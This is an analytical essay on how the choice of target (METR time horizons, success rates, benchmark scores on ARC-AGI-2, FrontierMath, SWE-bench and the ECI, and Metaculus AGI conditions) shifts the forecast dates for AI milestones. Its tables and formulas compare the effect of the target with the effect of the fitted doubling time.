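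The choice of 80 percent was also a judgment. Lifland argues that an AI whose skills were as evenly spread as a person's would need a success rate somewhat below 50 percent, because METR times only the people who succeed, and someone equally skilled would often fail to finish in the listed time. Current AI has much less even skills and might need more than 90 percent. He expects a superhuman coder's skills to be more even than current AI's, and settled on 80 percent partly because METR publishes 80 percent horizons. He and Jurkovic also point out that a change in the required success rate can be expressed as a change in the target. On Opus 4.6's curve, 10 work-years at 80 percent equals about 100 work-years at 50 percent.

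The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, whose milestone is the Automated Coder. This milestone is reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Moss, whose item-response model was discussed earlier, gives the model's requirement as an 80% horizon of 125 years. This parameter is adjustable, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, set it to 3 years and later to 1 year.

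*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 forecast had. Raising the target from 10 to 125 work-years could explain only part of this delay, since it adds 15 months if the doubling time D is four months. The project attributes much of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before coding is fully automated.

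The next table gives a date for each of these targets by extending the same constant doubling time from Opus 4.6. For targets that require 80% success, the starting point is the 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Years in the targets are work-years. The dates differ from the authors' own forecasts, which also allow for changes in the growth rate.

| Whose target | Horizon | Success rate | Date if D = 4 months | Date if D = 7 months |
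|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 1 month | 50% | May 2027 | spring 2028 |
| Greenblatt | 1 month | 80% | June 2028 | April 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, from April 2026 | 1 year | 80% | September 2029 | May 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, earlier | 3 years | 80% | March 2030 | April 2033 |
| Lifland, 2025 | 10 years | 80% | October 2030 | April 2034 |
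| AI Futures Model, according to Moss | 125 years | 80% | December 2031 | June 2036 |

### What Kokotajlo's shorter target changed

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, about a year and a half earlier. Cutting the target task length from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings. At his new doubling time of four months, that accounts for about six months, or a third of the shift.

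The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four reasons for the shift in its forecast and lists the shorter target last. The others are METR's new task suite, the results of newly tested models, and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to 4. If the doubling time stayed constant from Opus 4.6 onward, that cut alone would bring the date for a three-year target forward by about 18 months. The effects of the shorter target and the shorter doubling time add up to more than the actual shift, so the project's model must combine them differently, and their exact shares are unclear.

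Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, about as far as Kokotajlo's, though the update mentions no cut in his target. This suggests that the trend accounts for most of the shift in both forecasts. If growth is superexponential, the cut brings the date forward by even less than six months, because the doublings it removes are the last and fastest ones. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the cut brings the date forward by about two months.

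Kokotajlo cut his target because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The model's measured horizon had also helped persuade him that the trend was faster, so its release brought his date forward in two ways. His target therefore wasn't chosen independently of the trend, though this can be reasonable, since using a model may reveal something its score does not.

### Why Greenblatt's forecast doesn't end at one month

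Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, treats 80 percent success on one-month tasks as a milestone on the way to automated research. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates from a doubling time of 170 days and puts that milestone four years away, in 2029. Greenblatt then expects about two more years before AI fully automates research engineering, and roughly another 3 to 18 months before it automates all of AI research.

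Two years at 170 days per doubling is 4.3 doublings, or a factor of about 20. A forecaster who wanted a single target for automated research engineering could use about 20 work-months instead of one. The equivalent target is probably higher, because Greenblatt's two-year estimate already includes AI speeding up its own development. Lifland also multiplied his target by 20 to convert from real work to METR's tasks, but both figures are rough personal judgments, so their agreement is weak evidence.

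Greenblatt pauses at one month because he thinks that beyond this length, at 80 percent success, horizons lose their clear meaning and become a poor guide to what AI can do in practice. He thinks people need different skills for a project of several months than for a task of a day or a week, but that the skills that suffice for several months also suffice for several years. He expects AI to reach that kind of generality at longer task lengths than people do.

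Greenblatt's later forecast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The 90% horizon on those tasks would be only hours or days. Yet Greenblatt puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%. On his view, AI could pass METR's one-month target, and perhaps Lifland's ten years, on these tasks while full automation was still unlikely within two years. A target horizon is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which tasks it applies to.

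### Is any finite target long enough?

Kwa and colleagues argue that AGI would have an infinite horizon, because if an AI can complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least X percent, its X% horizon has no upper limit. The horizon would then have to grow faster than exponentially at some point and reach infinity on the date AGI arrives. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that the form of this acceleration is very uncertain, and that the one parameter that controls it can move the AI Futures Model's Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049.

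Lifland and Jurkovic doubt that the horizon must become infinite. METR compares AI with a fixed success rate. If an AI's success keeps falling as tasks get longer, it drops below that rate at some length, however capable the AI is. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* similarly argues that an infinite 50% horizon would require a success curve with no slope.

METR's conclusion follows from its premise, so the disagreement is about whether AGI has to meet that premise. An AI that matched people at every task length, failing more often on long projects as they do, would be human-level by Ngo's comparative test but still have a finite 50% horizon.

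A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog proposed a maximum target horizon of 10 years. An engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software engineering does 10 years of it, so the reader argued that an AI with an 80% horizon of that length would already be superhuman. But the superhuman coder has to do as good a job as all of a company's programmers combined. In a year, 125 engineers do 125 work-years, so a target longer than one career could make sense for this milestone.

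The multi-year targets in the table above are very hard to interpret, though. METR observes that most tasks that take people months involve working with others, while every task in its suite is self-contained. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no feedback at all. METR's suite can't be used to tell which, because none of its tasks involve back-and-forth between an AI and a person. No one could currently test whether an AI had met any of these targets.

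### Whose month is it?

A month can mean 730 calendar hours or 167 working hours. METR uses 167 because people can't work around the clock. A forecaster who compares METR's horizons with a calendar month sets the target 2.1 doublings too high, which makes the date eight to nine months too late if the doubling time is four months and 15 months too late if it is seven. Confusing calendar years with work-years has the same effect. Using Lifland and Jurkovic's 160-hour work-month instead of METR's moves the date by only about a week.

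The crossing date also depends on who does the month of work. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's code fixes. If that ratio held for long projects, a month of an experienced employee's work would be 5 to 18 months in METR's units. With a four-month doubling time, the crossing date would then move from May 2027 to between February and September 2028.

The maintainers fixed three of the problems in 5 minutes each, while contractors took 69, 81 and 93 minutes. A fourth problem took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113. Contractors took about 14 to 19 times as long on the short fixes but less than 6 times as long on the longer one, so the ratio doesn't seem to hold for longer tasks. The difference was always between 64 and 93 minutes, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code than a general slowness.

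Four fixes are very little evidence, and the contractor's solution to the longest one still needed changes. But Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with estimates of how long they would take an engineer who has spent a few hours with the code. On four problems estimated at about 4 minutes, METR's contractors took 33 minutes on average, more than 8 times the estimate. On two problems estimated at about two hours, they took 2 hours 12 minutes, or 1.1 times the estimate.

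A fixed learning time of an hour and a half would be negligible in a one-month project, although larger projects presumably take longer to learn. If a newcomer needed a full month to get started, a project that took an experienced employee one month would take the newcomer two. That would double the target and delay the date by four months, rather than the 9 to 17 months implied by multiplying the target by 5 to 18.

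Measuring against less skilled engineers can lower the target. Kwa and colleagues think their testers are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. If an average engineer who knew the project took twice as long as an equally prepared tester, a month of that engineer's work would be only half a month in METR's units, and AI would match it one doubling sooner. Requiring AI to match the best engineers has the opposite effect, which is one reason Lifland raised his target.

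### When benchmark tasks are easier than jobs

Suppose that AI's horizon on real work is shorter than its horizon on benchmark tasks by a factor g. The crossing date is then

```
crossing date = t0 + D · log2(H*/(h_p/g))
              = t0 + D · log2(g · H*/h_p)
```

The second line is the usual formula with the target multiplied by g, so a gap between the benchmark and the job has the same effect as a higher target.

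METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an idea of how large such gaps can be, with horizon estimates from nine existing benchmarks inside and outside software. In early 2025, AI had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, mathematics contests and scientific questions, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, as mentioned earlier, which put AI about two years behind in that domain. For self-driving, data on Tesla's system gave a doubling time of about 20 months. At that pace, going from a 12-hour horizon to a work-month would take more than six years.

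The target for a whole job depends on the slowest skill the job needs. If a job requires both programming and operating a computer by sight, and both horizons double every four months, AI reaches one-month tasks in that job between February and July 2029 instead of May 2027. This estimate is shaky because the computer-use benchmarks offered only overall scores, so METR had to assume a slope for the success curve. OSWorld, the paper behind one of these benchmarks, traces 75 percent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better tools might fix quickly.

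METR expects real tasks to be harder for AI than benchmark tasks, even within one domain, because benchmarks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. METR doesn't know whether the result is a constant gap or slower improvement on real tasks. A forecaster can correct for a constant gap by raising the target. If AI improves more slowly on real tasks, no fixed adjustment is enough, because the delay grows with each doubling.

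Jurkovic used METR's data to measure one such gap in months, by taking the best success rate on messier tasks and finding when an AI had first beaten it on tidier ones. For tasks under an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60 percent on the messier half in February 2025, 15 months after an AI had passed that rate on the tidier half. For longer tasks the lag was seven months. But none of METR's tasks is very messy. They average 3.2 on its 16-point messiness scale and never exceed 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues rate writing a good research paper at 9 to 15.

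Near the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, each extra point of messiness lowers the success rate by 8 percentage points, as much as making the task 1.7 times as long. A research paper is 6 to 12 points messier than METR's average task. By rough extrapolation, it would be as hard for AI as a tidy task 25 to 650 times as long, which would move the target date 18 to 37 months later if the doubling time D is four months. The upper end is especially speculative, because messiness explains only a quarter of the variation in AI success that task length leaves unexplained, and METR chose factors that it expected to be hard for AI.

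One can also keep the target unchanged and add a delay for each difficulty it omits. Lifland and Jurkovic did this in a second version of their forecast, which first requires 80 percent success on tidy tasks that take about two to four weeks. Lifland then added 3 months for large codebases, 6 for working without outside feedback, 1.4 for handling several projects at once, 1.7 for the specialized work of AI companies and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. The delays total about 18 months, excluding an allowance for cost and speed.

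Raising the target from about 90 hours, the median of his range for tidy tasks, to 10 years would take 35 months at the 4.5-month doubling time he then used. Adding up the medians of the separate delays understates their likely total, and superexponential growth would shorten the 35 months, so the two methods disagree less than these figures suggest. Lifland trusts the separate delays more because they make each assumption explicit, but they are no less subjective. Jurkovic allowed 3 months for the lack of outside feedback alone, while professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch allowed 18.

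### Two milestones, twenty years apart

For tasks that take a person eight hours, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expects AI to reach 80 percent success in 2030. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the same panel's median date for AGI as 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. AGI here means AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

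The first date is already cautious compared with METR's trend. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, so reaching eight hours would take 2.8 doublings. That puts the eight-hour mark in January 2027 if the doubling time D is four months and in September 2027 if it is seven.

A longer target can't by itself explain the 20 years between the two milestones. Even with a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would double 34 times between 2030 and 2050 and reach about 85 million work-years. For the 80% horizon to grow from eight hours to 125 work-years in that time, the doubling time would have to be about 16 months. The median expert must therefore expect much slower growth after 2030, or expect AGI to be delayed by occupations with demands that METR's software tasks don't measure, however long the tasks are.

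## What if the target is a benchmark score?

Many forecasts use a benchmark score as the target instead of a task length. The target might be to solve 90 percent of a fixed set of test problems. A score can't exceed 100 percent, so it has to rise more slowly as it nears the top, whereas a time horizon can keep doubling. Raising the target therefore delays the milestone date only a little in the middle of the scale but can delay it a lot near the top. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, one AI system passed both 75 and 80 percent in February 2026, but the best score did not pass 90 percent until July and reached 95 percent only in September.

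### The crossing date on an S-curve

Forecasters usually fit the best score over time with a logistic S-curve:

```
s(t) = U / (1 + exp(−k(t − t_mid)))
```

Here U is the ceiling, the highest score the benchmark allows, t_mid is the date on which the score is half of U, and k sets the speed. Solving for t gives the crossing date for a target score s:

```
t_s = t_mid + (1/k) · ln(s/(U − s))
```

The fraction s/(U − s) is the odds of success, measured against the ceiling U. These odds double every (ln 2)/k, just as horizons double every D.

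If all the tasks in a benchmark have the same length and difficulty and the horizon doubles every D, METR's success curve implies that the score follows a logistic curve in time, with an upper limit U of 100 percent and a growth rate k of β · ln 2/D. For Opus 4.6 and a D of four months, the odds of success double about every seven months, and the score takes as long to rise from 50 to 80 percent as the lag between the 50% and 80% horizons. Real benchmarks mix short and long tasks, so their scores rise more gradually.

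The following invented example shows the cost of raising the target when the odds double every two months:

| Ceiling U | From 50 to 80 | From 80 to 90 | From 90 to 95 | From 95 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 months | 2.3 months | 2.2 months | 4.8 months |
| 96 | 4.4 months | 3.2 months | 5.3 months | never |
| 94 | 4.7 months | 4.0 months | never | never |

With a ceiling of 100, the five points from 90 to 95 take more than half as long as the 30 points from 50 to 80. With a ceiling of 96, they take longer than those 30 points. Near the ceiling, each halving of the remaining distance takes about one doubling time of the odds. Lowering the ceiling from 97 to 96 moves the date for 50 percent by about two days and the date for 95 percent by two months.

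Early scores barely constrain the ceiling, and METR rejected an S-shaped trend in horizons partly for this reason. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) found that S-curves fitted to time series tend to predict poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point, where growth starts to slow.

The curve's shape matters less than its ceiling. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted a logistic curve, a straight line and a Gompertz curve to the best scores on 14 benchmarks. A Gompertz curve is an S-curve with a slower final approach to the ceiling. If a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve both have a ceiling of 100 and take four months to go from 50 to 80, the logistic curve takes 2.2 months to go from 90 to 95 and the Gompertz curve takes 2.5. Lowering the ceiling by four points adds about ten times as much time as switching from the logistic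 curve to the Gompertz curve.

### How ARC-AGI-2 fell

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few examples of a pattern on a colored grid, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In May 2025 the best score was 3.0 percent, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark. The record reached 72.9 percent in February 2026 and 84.6 percent days later. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) credits the 84.6 percent score to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The best score was 92.5 percent in July, and in September OpenAI reported 95.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra in its own table.

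Raising the target from 75 to 80 would not have changed the date, because the same system passed both. Raising it from 80 to 90 would have delayed the date by five months, and going from 90 to 95 would have added another two. On a smooth S-curve with a ceiling of 100, those last two steps would take about the same time. But the record score rises only when someone releases a better system, so a target just above the current record cannot be reached until the next release.

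The pace also slowed. Assuming a ceiling of 100, the odds doubled every 1.2 months between May 2025 and Gemini's result, and every 3.7 months from then until September. Someone who extended the earlier pace in February would have expected 95 percent by about mid-April, nearly five months too early. The starting score of 3.0 percent is unreliable, since the benchmark's authors treat anything below 5 percent as noise. If the true starting score was lower, the early pace was faster and the forecast would have been further off.

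Estimating the ceiling from the data would have caused the opposite error. A logistic curve through the scores from May, February (84.6 percent) and July has a ceiling of about 93 percent, so on that curve AI would never reach 95 percent, but it did so in two months. Sandberg and colleagues recommend looking for data that extend past the inflection point. These data did, but three scores determine the curve's three parameters exactly, which leaves no data for checking the fit.

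The record also depends on how much computing a system may use. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* notes that the best entry reached 24 percent under the limits of the ARC contest on Kaggle. Systems without those limits had already met a target of 80 percent while it was still far off for contest entries.

In late October 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 to be 96.5 percent. They gave a 25 percent chance that it would be below 94.4 percent, even though OpenAI had already reported a higher score, perhaps because they doubted that a company's own figure would count.

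### Why the ceiling may be below 100

As with METR's tasks, faulty items can put the ceiling below 100 percent. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, an AI that solved all 500 problems honestly would score about 84 percent.

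*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that the best model scored well above that, at 96 to 97 percent in independent tests. A flawed test may still accept some correct solutions, and a model that saw the official fix during training can reproduce the details the test checks for. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems. A forecaster therefore can't set U just by subtracting the faulty items.

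Fixing errors in a benchmark can also move the ceiling. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. A correct answer earns nothing when the answer key is wrong, so fixing the key raises U and can make a previously unreachable target reachable without any change in AI.

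### A score forecast and its outcome

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified in two steps. It first fitted a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings, which rank models by which of two answers people prefer, against release date. It then fitted a logistic curve from Elo to benchmark score. Because the fitted line makes Elo linear in release date, the predicted score follows the S-curve above, with U set to 100 percent.

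They tested this two-step method on older benchmarks by hiding the later results. Its typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, against 12.5 when they predicted the score from the date alone. Near the top of the scale, even a 9.5-point error can move a milestone date by months. At roughly the pace of their SWE-bench forecast, getting from 80.5 to 90 percent takes about five months.

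The forecast was 87 percent by January 2026 and 90 percent around March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval for the 90 percent date of October 2025 to September 2027. The best models scored 96 to 97 percent by the summer of 2026, so they reached 90 percent within the interval and no more than a few months after the central estimate. This counts in favor of the method, although the summer score doesn't show whether the January prediction was right.

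The forecast pace was also about right. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* fitted scores from October 2024 to July 2026 and found that the odds of success grew 5.8-fold a year, doubling every 4.7 months. The forecast's two dates imply about the same doubling time, though they are too close together to give a precise estimate.

The software around the model moved the forecast most. With a simple set of tools and no special prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems, while the best public setup with the same model solved 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues expected simple setups to reach 90% in January 2028, 22 months later than the best ones. That gap is longer than the lag between the 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.6, assuming a four-month doubling time.

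The intervals around these dates extend much further after the central date than before it, because the wait is inversely proportional to the rate of progress, k. If progress is half as fast as estimated, the wait doubles, but if it is twice as fast, the wait only halves. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 is the level of human experts, the central date was December 2026 and the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

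More recent work also supports using the trend for short forecasts. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that methods that extend past scores over time predicted later scores much better than a plain average of all earlier scores. When predicting a month ahead, they also beat the assumption that the next score would equal the last one. Predicting next month's score is much easier than predicting when AI will reach the last few points on a benchmark.

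### An index without a ceiling

One way around the ceiling is to combine many benchmarks into one index, as the research institute Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index can keep rising because the odds of success have no upper limit, even though the score does, and because harder benchmarks can still separate models that have all mastered the easy ones. The ECI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

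The index has risen along a nearly straight line, so the crossing date needs no logarithm:

```
crossing date = t0 + (E* − E0)/r
```

E0 is the index at date t0, E* is the target and r is the number of points gained per year. The best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. Epoch AI earlier estimated a rise of about 15 points a year since April 2024. Raising the target by 15 points therefore moves the projected date about a year later, wherever the target is on the scale.

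The growth rate may change, though. Models without such reasoning gained only 6 points a year. At that pace, 20 points would take 40 months instead of 17.

Choosing E* is the harder problem. There is no agreed ECI score for transformative AI, and scores have meaning only relative to one another. A target of 170, for example, is as far above GPT-5's score as GPT-5's is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Extrapolation gives a fairly precise date for reaching 170, although nobody has worked out what reaching it would mean in practice. The trend line gets there at the beginning of January 2027. The upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval reached it in August 2026, and the lower edge, extended at its current slope, reaches it around April 2027.

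A forecaster could give an ECI score meaning by matching it to a time horizon. The baseline forecast gives AI a 50% horizon of one work-month in May 2027, when the ECI trend is at about 175. But a target of 175 chosen this way has the uncertainty of both the horizon forecast and the index.

### Targets with several conditions

Some forecasts require several achievements at once. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put such a target to forecasters on Metaculus. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can:

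- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversation
- score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
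- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers on one task and report its progress on another, so a company can't meet the target by bundling four specialized programs.

The crossing date is the date when the last condition is met. Raising the Winograd target from 90 to 95 percent would not change that date if AI reached 95 percent before it passed the Turing test. When the dates are uncertain, the median date for meeting all the conditions can be later than the median for any one of them. If each of four independent conditions has an 80 percent chance of being met by some date, the chance that all four are met by then is only 41 percent. The effect is smaller in practice because real conditions are not independent, since better AI helps with all of them.

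The median forecast has moved both ways:

| Forecast made | Median date | Time left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2022 | October 2042 | about 20 years | The Decoder |
| About 2023 | January 2026 | about 3 years | The Decoder |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months | Anthony |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months | Metaculus |

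Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median date moved 14 months later, although the best ECI score rose by about 12 points. Faster general progress did not bring this target closer, which makes sense if one especially hard condition sets the date. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with an opponent. Unlike the items of a fixed benchmark, the judges' questions can change as the judges learn what gives an AI away.

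The limit on SAT exams in the training data could be an obstacle that greater ability doesn't help with. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, and it may be very hard to show that the text included fewer than ten exams.

By October 2026 the median had moved almost ten months earlier again. GPT-6 Astra's release in September may be part of the reason. The forecasters' lower quartile was 23 September 2026, a month in the past, so they gave about a one in four chance that some system had already met the conditions but the question hadn't been settled. A stricter Metaculus question, which drops the word "weakly", had a median of November 2030, so the stricter definition put the median a little over three years later.

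### When AI passes the test but not the milestone

FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The best score was about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Someone who had used a score of 90 percent on Tier 4 as the threshold for automated mathematical research would have to say that the milestone was reached in September 2026.

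The result reflects mathematical ability, and OpenAI credits Astra with helping to solve open problems. But a benchmark supplies the problems, and a program can check the answers. Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on and notice when an approach is failing. OpenAI's agents succeeded only 35 percent of the time on the company's own research tasks of four to eight hours.

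A saturated benchmark can't show how much further AI has to go, because every stronger system gets the same score. Researchers then switch to a harder test, which moves the milestone date later. The best models score 96 to 97 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so they have already passed a 90 percent target there. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* gives best scores of 43 to 64 percent on harder variants, such as SWE-bench Pro, that also test programming. If the odds of success on those variants also double every 4.7 months, AI will reach 90 percent 11 to 17 months after those scores.

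The same model can reach or miss a target score on the same benchmark depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent with its Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found a large effect of this kind with GPT-5.6 Sol.

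Comparing scores from different harnesses also distorts the trend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, so the fair comparison still shows a gain of 54.9 points in two months.

With the Provider Adapter, the score reaches 90 percent no later than September 2026. With the Standard harness, the odds must double 2.4 more times to reach that target. That would take about a month at the pace between Sol and Astra, but nine months at the pace of ARC-AGI-2 after February 2026. Two models are far too few to establish a trend, so neither figure is much of a forecast. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which is a reason to use the later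 date for an AGI milestone.

ARC Prize did not say that either score made Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, and as efficiently. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard afterwards. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

It also predicted that AI would need more moves than people to learn a game, even after AI could win. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. People who design a benchmark to find what AI still lacks can therefore misjudge which gap will last, and a forecaster who uses a score on that benchmark as a milestone then makes the same mistake.

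## Do these choices move the date more than the fitted trend does?

The success rate and the trend matter about equally for one-month tasks, but the trend matters more for much longer ones. Starting from Opus 4.6 with a four-month doubling time, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 delays the date for one-month tasks by 13 months, and a seven-month doubling time delays it by 11. For a target of 125 work-years, the stricter success rate still adds 13 months, but the slower trend adds 43. The choice of target matters about as much as the trend at that distance, since 125 work-years comes 42 months after one work-month even if horizons double every four months.

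### METR's case for the slope

In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues argue that the doubling time affects the extrapolated date far more than the exact horizon does. Their example starts from OpenAI's o1, which had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a work-month. With a doubling time of 218 days, AI would reach a work-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, one more doubling would be needed, adding 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, all eight doublings would be slower, adding 4.8 years.

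The same arithmetic applies to the target, because doubling the target has the same effect as halving the horizon:

```
delay from a longer target        = D · log2(H2/H1)
delay from a longer doubling time = (D2 − D1) · log2(H*/h_p)
```

H1 and H2 are the shorter and longer targets, and D1 and D2 are the shorter and longer doubling times. Each extra month of doubling time delays the milestone date by one month for every doubling that remains.

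But METR's comparison applies the same percentage error to both quantities, and forecasters are much less sure of the target than of the doubling time. The top of the paper's confidence interval for the doubling time is only 1.4 times the bottom. Over eight doublings, that range shifts the date by 19 months. To delay the date by 4.8 years by changing only the target, a forecaster would have to make the target 256 times as long, or about 21 work-years. That length is well within the range of targets that forecasters have used.

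In the appendix, Kwa and colleagues address a different worry, that METR may have measured the horizons badly. They point out that even if all their horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to AI agents that can do many tasks that take days or weeks. At seven months per doubling, a tenfold error shifts the date by 23 months. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa repeats that the important results were the slope and the extrapolation to a one-month horizon, not the exact horizon of any one model. This is a good reply to critics of the measurements, but it doesn't show how much a forecaster's choice of target matters.

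Errors in the measured horizons can also change the slope of the trend. Kwa relays a caveat from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human completion times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Suppose the AI time horizon appears to have doubled eight times in 32 months, but the longest tasks really take half as long as METR estimates. The horizon then doubled only seven times, with a doubling time of about 4.6 months instead of 4. Starting from a corrected horizon of 6 hours instead of 12, AI reaches one-month tasks nearly seven months later than in the baseline. Four of those months come from the lower starting point and the rest from the slower doubling. Kwa expects the effect on the long-run trend to be small because METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. A trend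 fitted only to recent models covers fewer doublings, so this error affects it more.

### What METR's two-year interval leaves out

Kwa and colleagues also tested how much their one-month date depends on the data. For each source of error, they perturbed the data 10,000 times and recorded the resulting dates. They resampled the tasks, runs and models, tried ten combinations of task weighting and regularization, and multiplied the task lengths by random noise as large as the spread in human times. The resulting 80 percent interval is about two years wide. It ends in mid-2031 according to the paper's introduction but in mid-2030 according to its discussion, and only the second date fits that width.

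All of these variations keep the 50 percent success rate, the 167-hour target, the exponential trend and the rule that every attempt either passes or fails. At the paper's doubling time of 207 days, requiring 80 percent success would delay the date by 14 to 18 months. A target of one work-year would delay it by two years, as much as the whole interval, and a target of 125 work-years would delay it by six years. Lifland's range of targets for a superhuman coder would alone spread the date over nearly eight years.

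METR's interval leaves out future changes in the trend and whether benchmark results carry over to real work. METR says these are "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". METR also fitted a trend to models from 2024 and 2025 alone, which puts about half the probability in late 2026 or 2027. It has little confidence in that trend because it rests on seven frontier models, but this section's baseline, which has a four-month doubling time, is close to it.

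### The full grid

The next table combines two success rates, three targets and two doubling times. Every extrapolation starts from Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last column is calculated from unrounded dates.

| Success rate | Target | D = 4 months | D = 7 months | Delay from the slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One work-month | May 2027 | April 2028 | 11 months |
| 50% | One work-year | July 2028 | May 2030 | 22 months |
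| 50% | 125 work-years | November 2030 | June 2034 | 43 months |
| 80% | One work-month | June 2028 | April 2030 | 21 months |
| 80% | One work-year | September 2029 | May 2032 | 32 months |
| 80% | 125 work-years | December 2031 | June 2036 | 53 months |

The earliest and latest dates are nine years apart, although both come from measurements of the same AI. The choices also increase each other's effect. For a one-month target, requiring 80 percent success delays the date by 13 months and using the slower trend delays it by 11, but doing both delays it by 35. This is because the stricter success rate adds 3.4 doublings, each of which takes three months longer on the slower trend.

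The next table compares these effects by changing one thing at a time from a baseline of 50 percent success and a doubling time of four months.

| Change | One work-month | 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% success instead of 50%, on METR's curve | 28 months later | 28 months later |
| Target 12 times as long | 14 months later | 14 months later |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 13 months later | 13 months later |
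| D of 7 months instead of 4 | 11 months later | 43 months later |
| Starting horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes | 5 months later | 5 months later |
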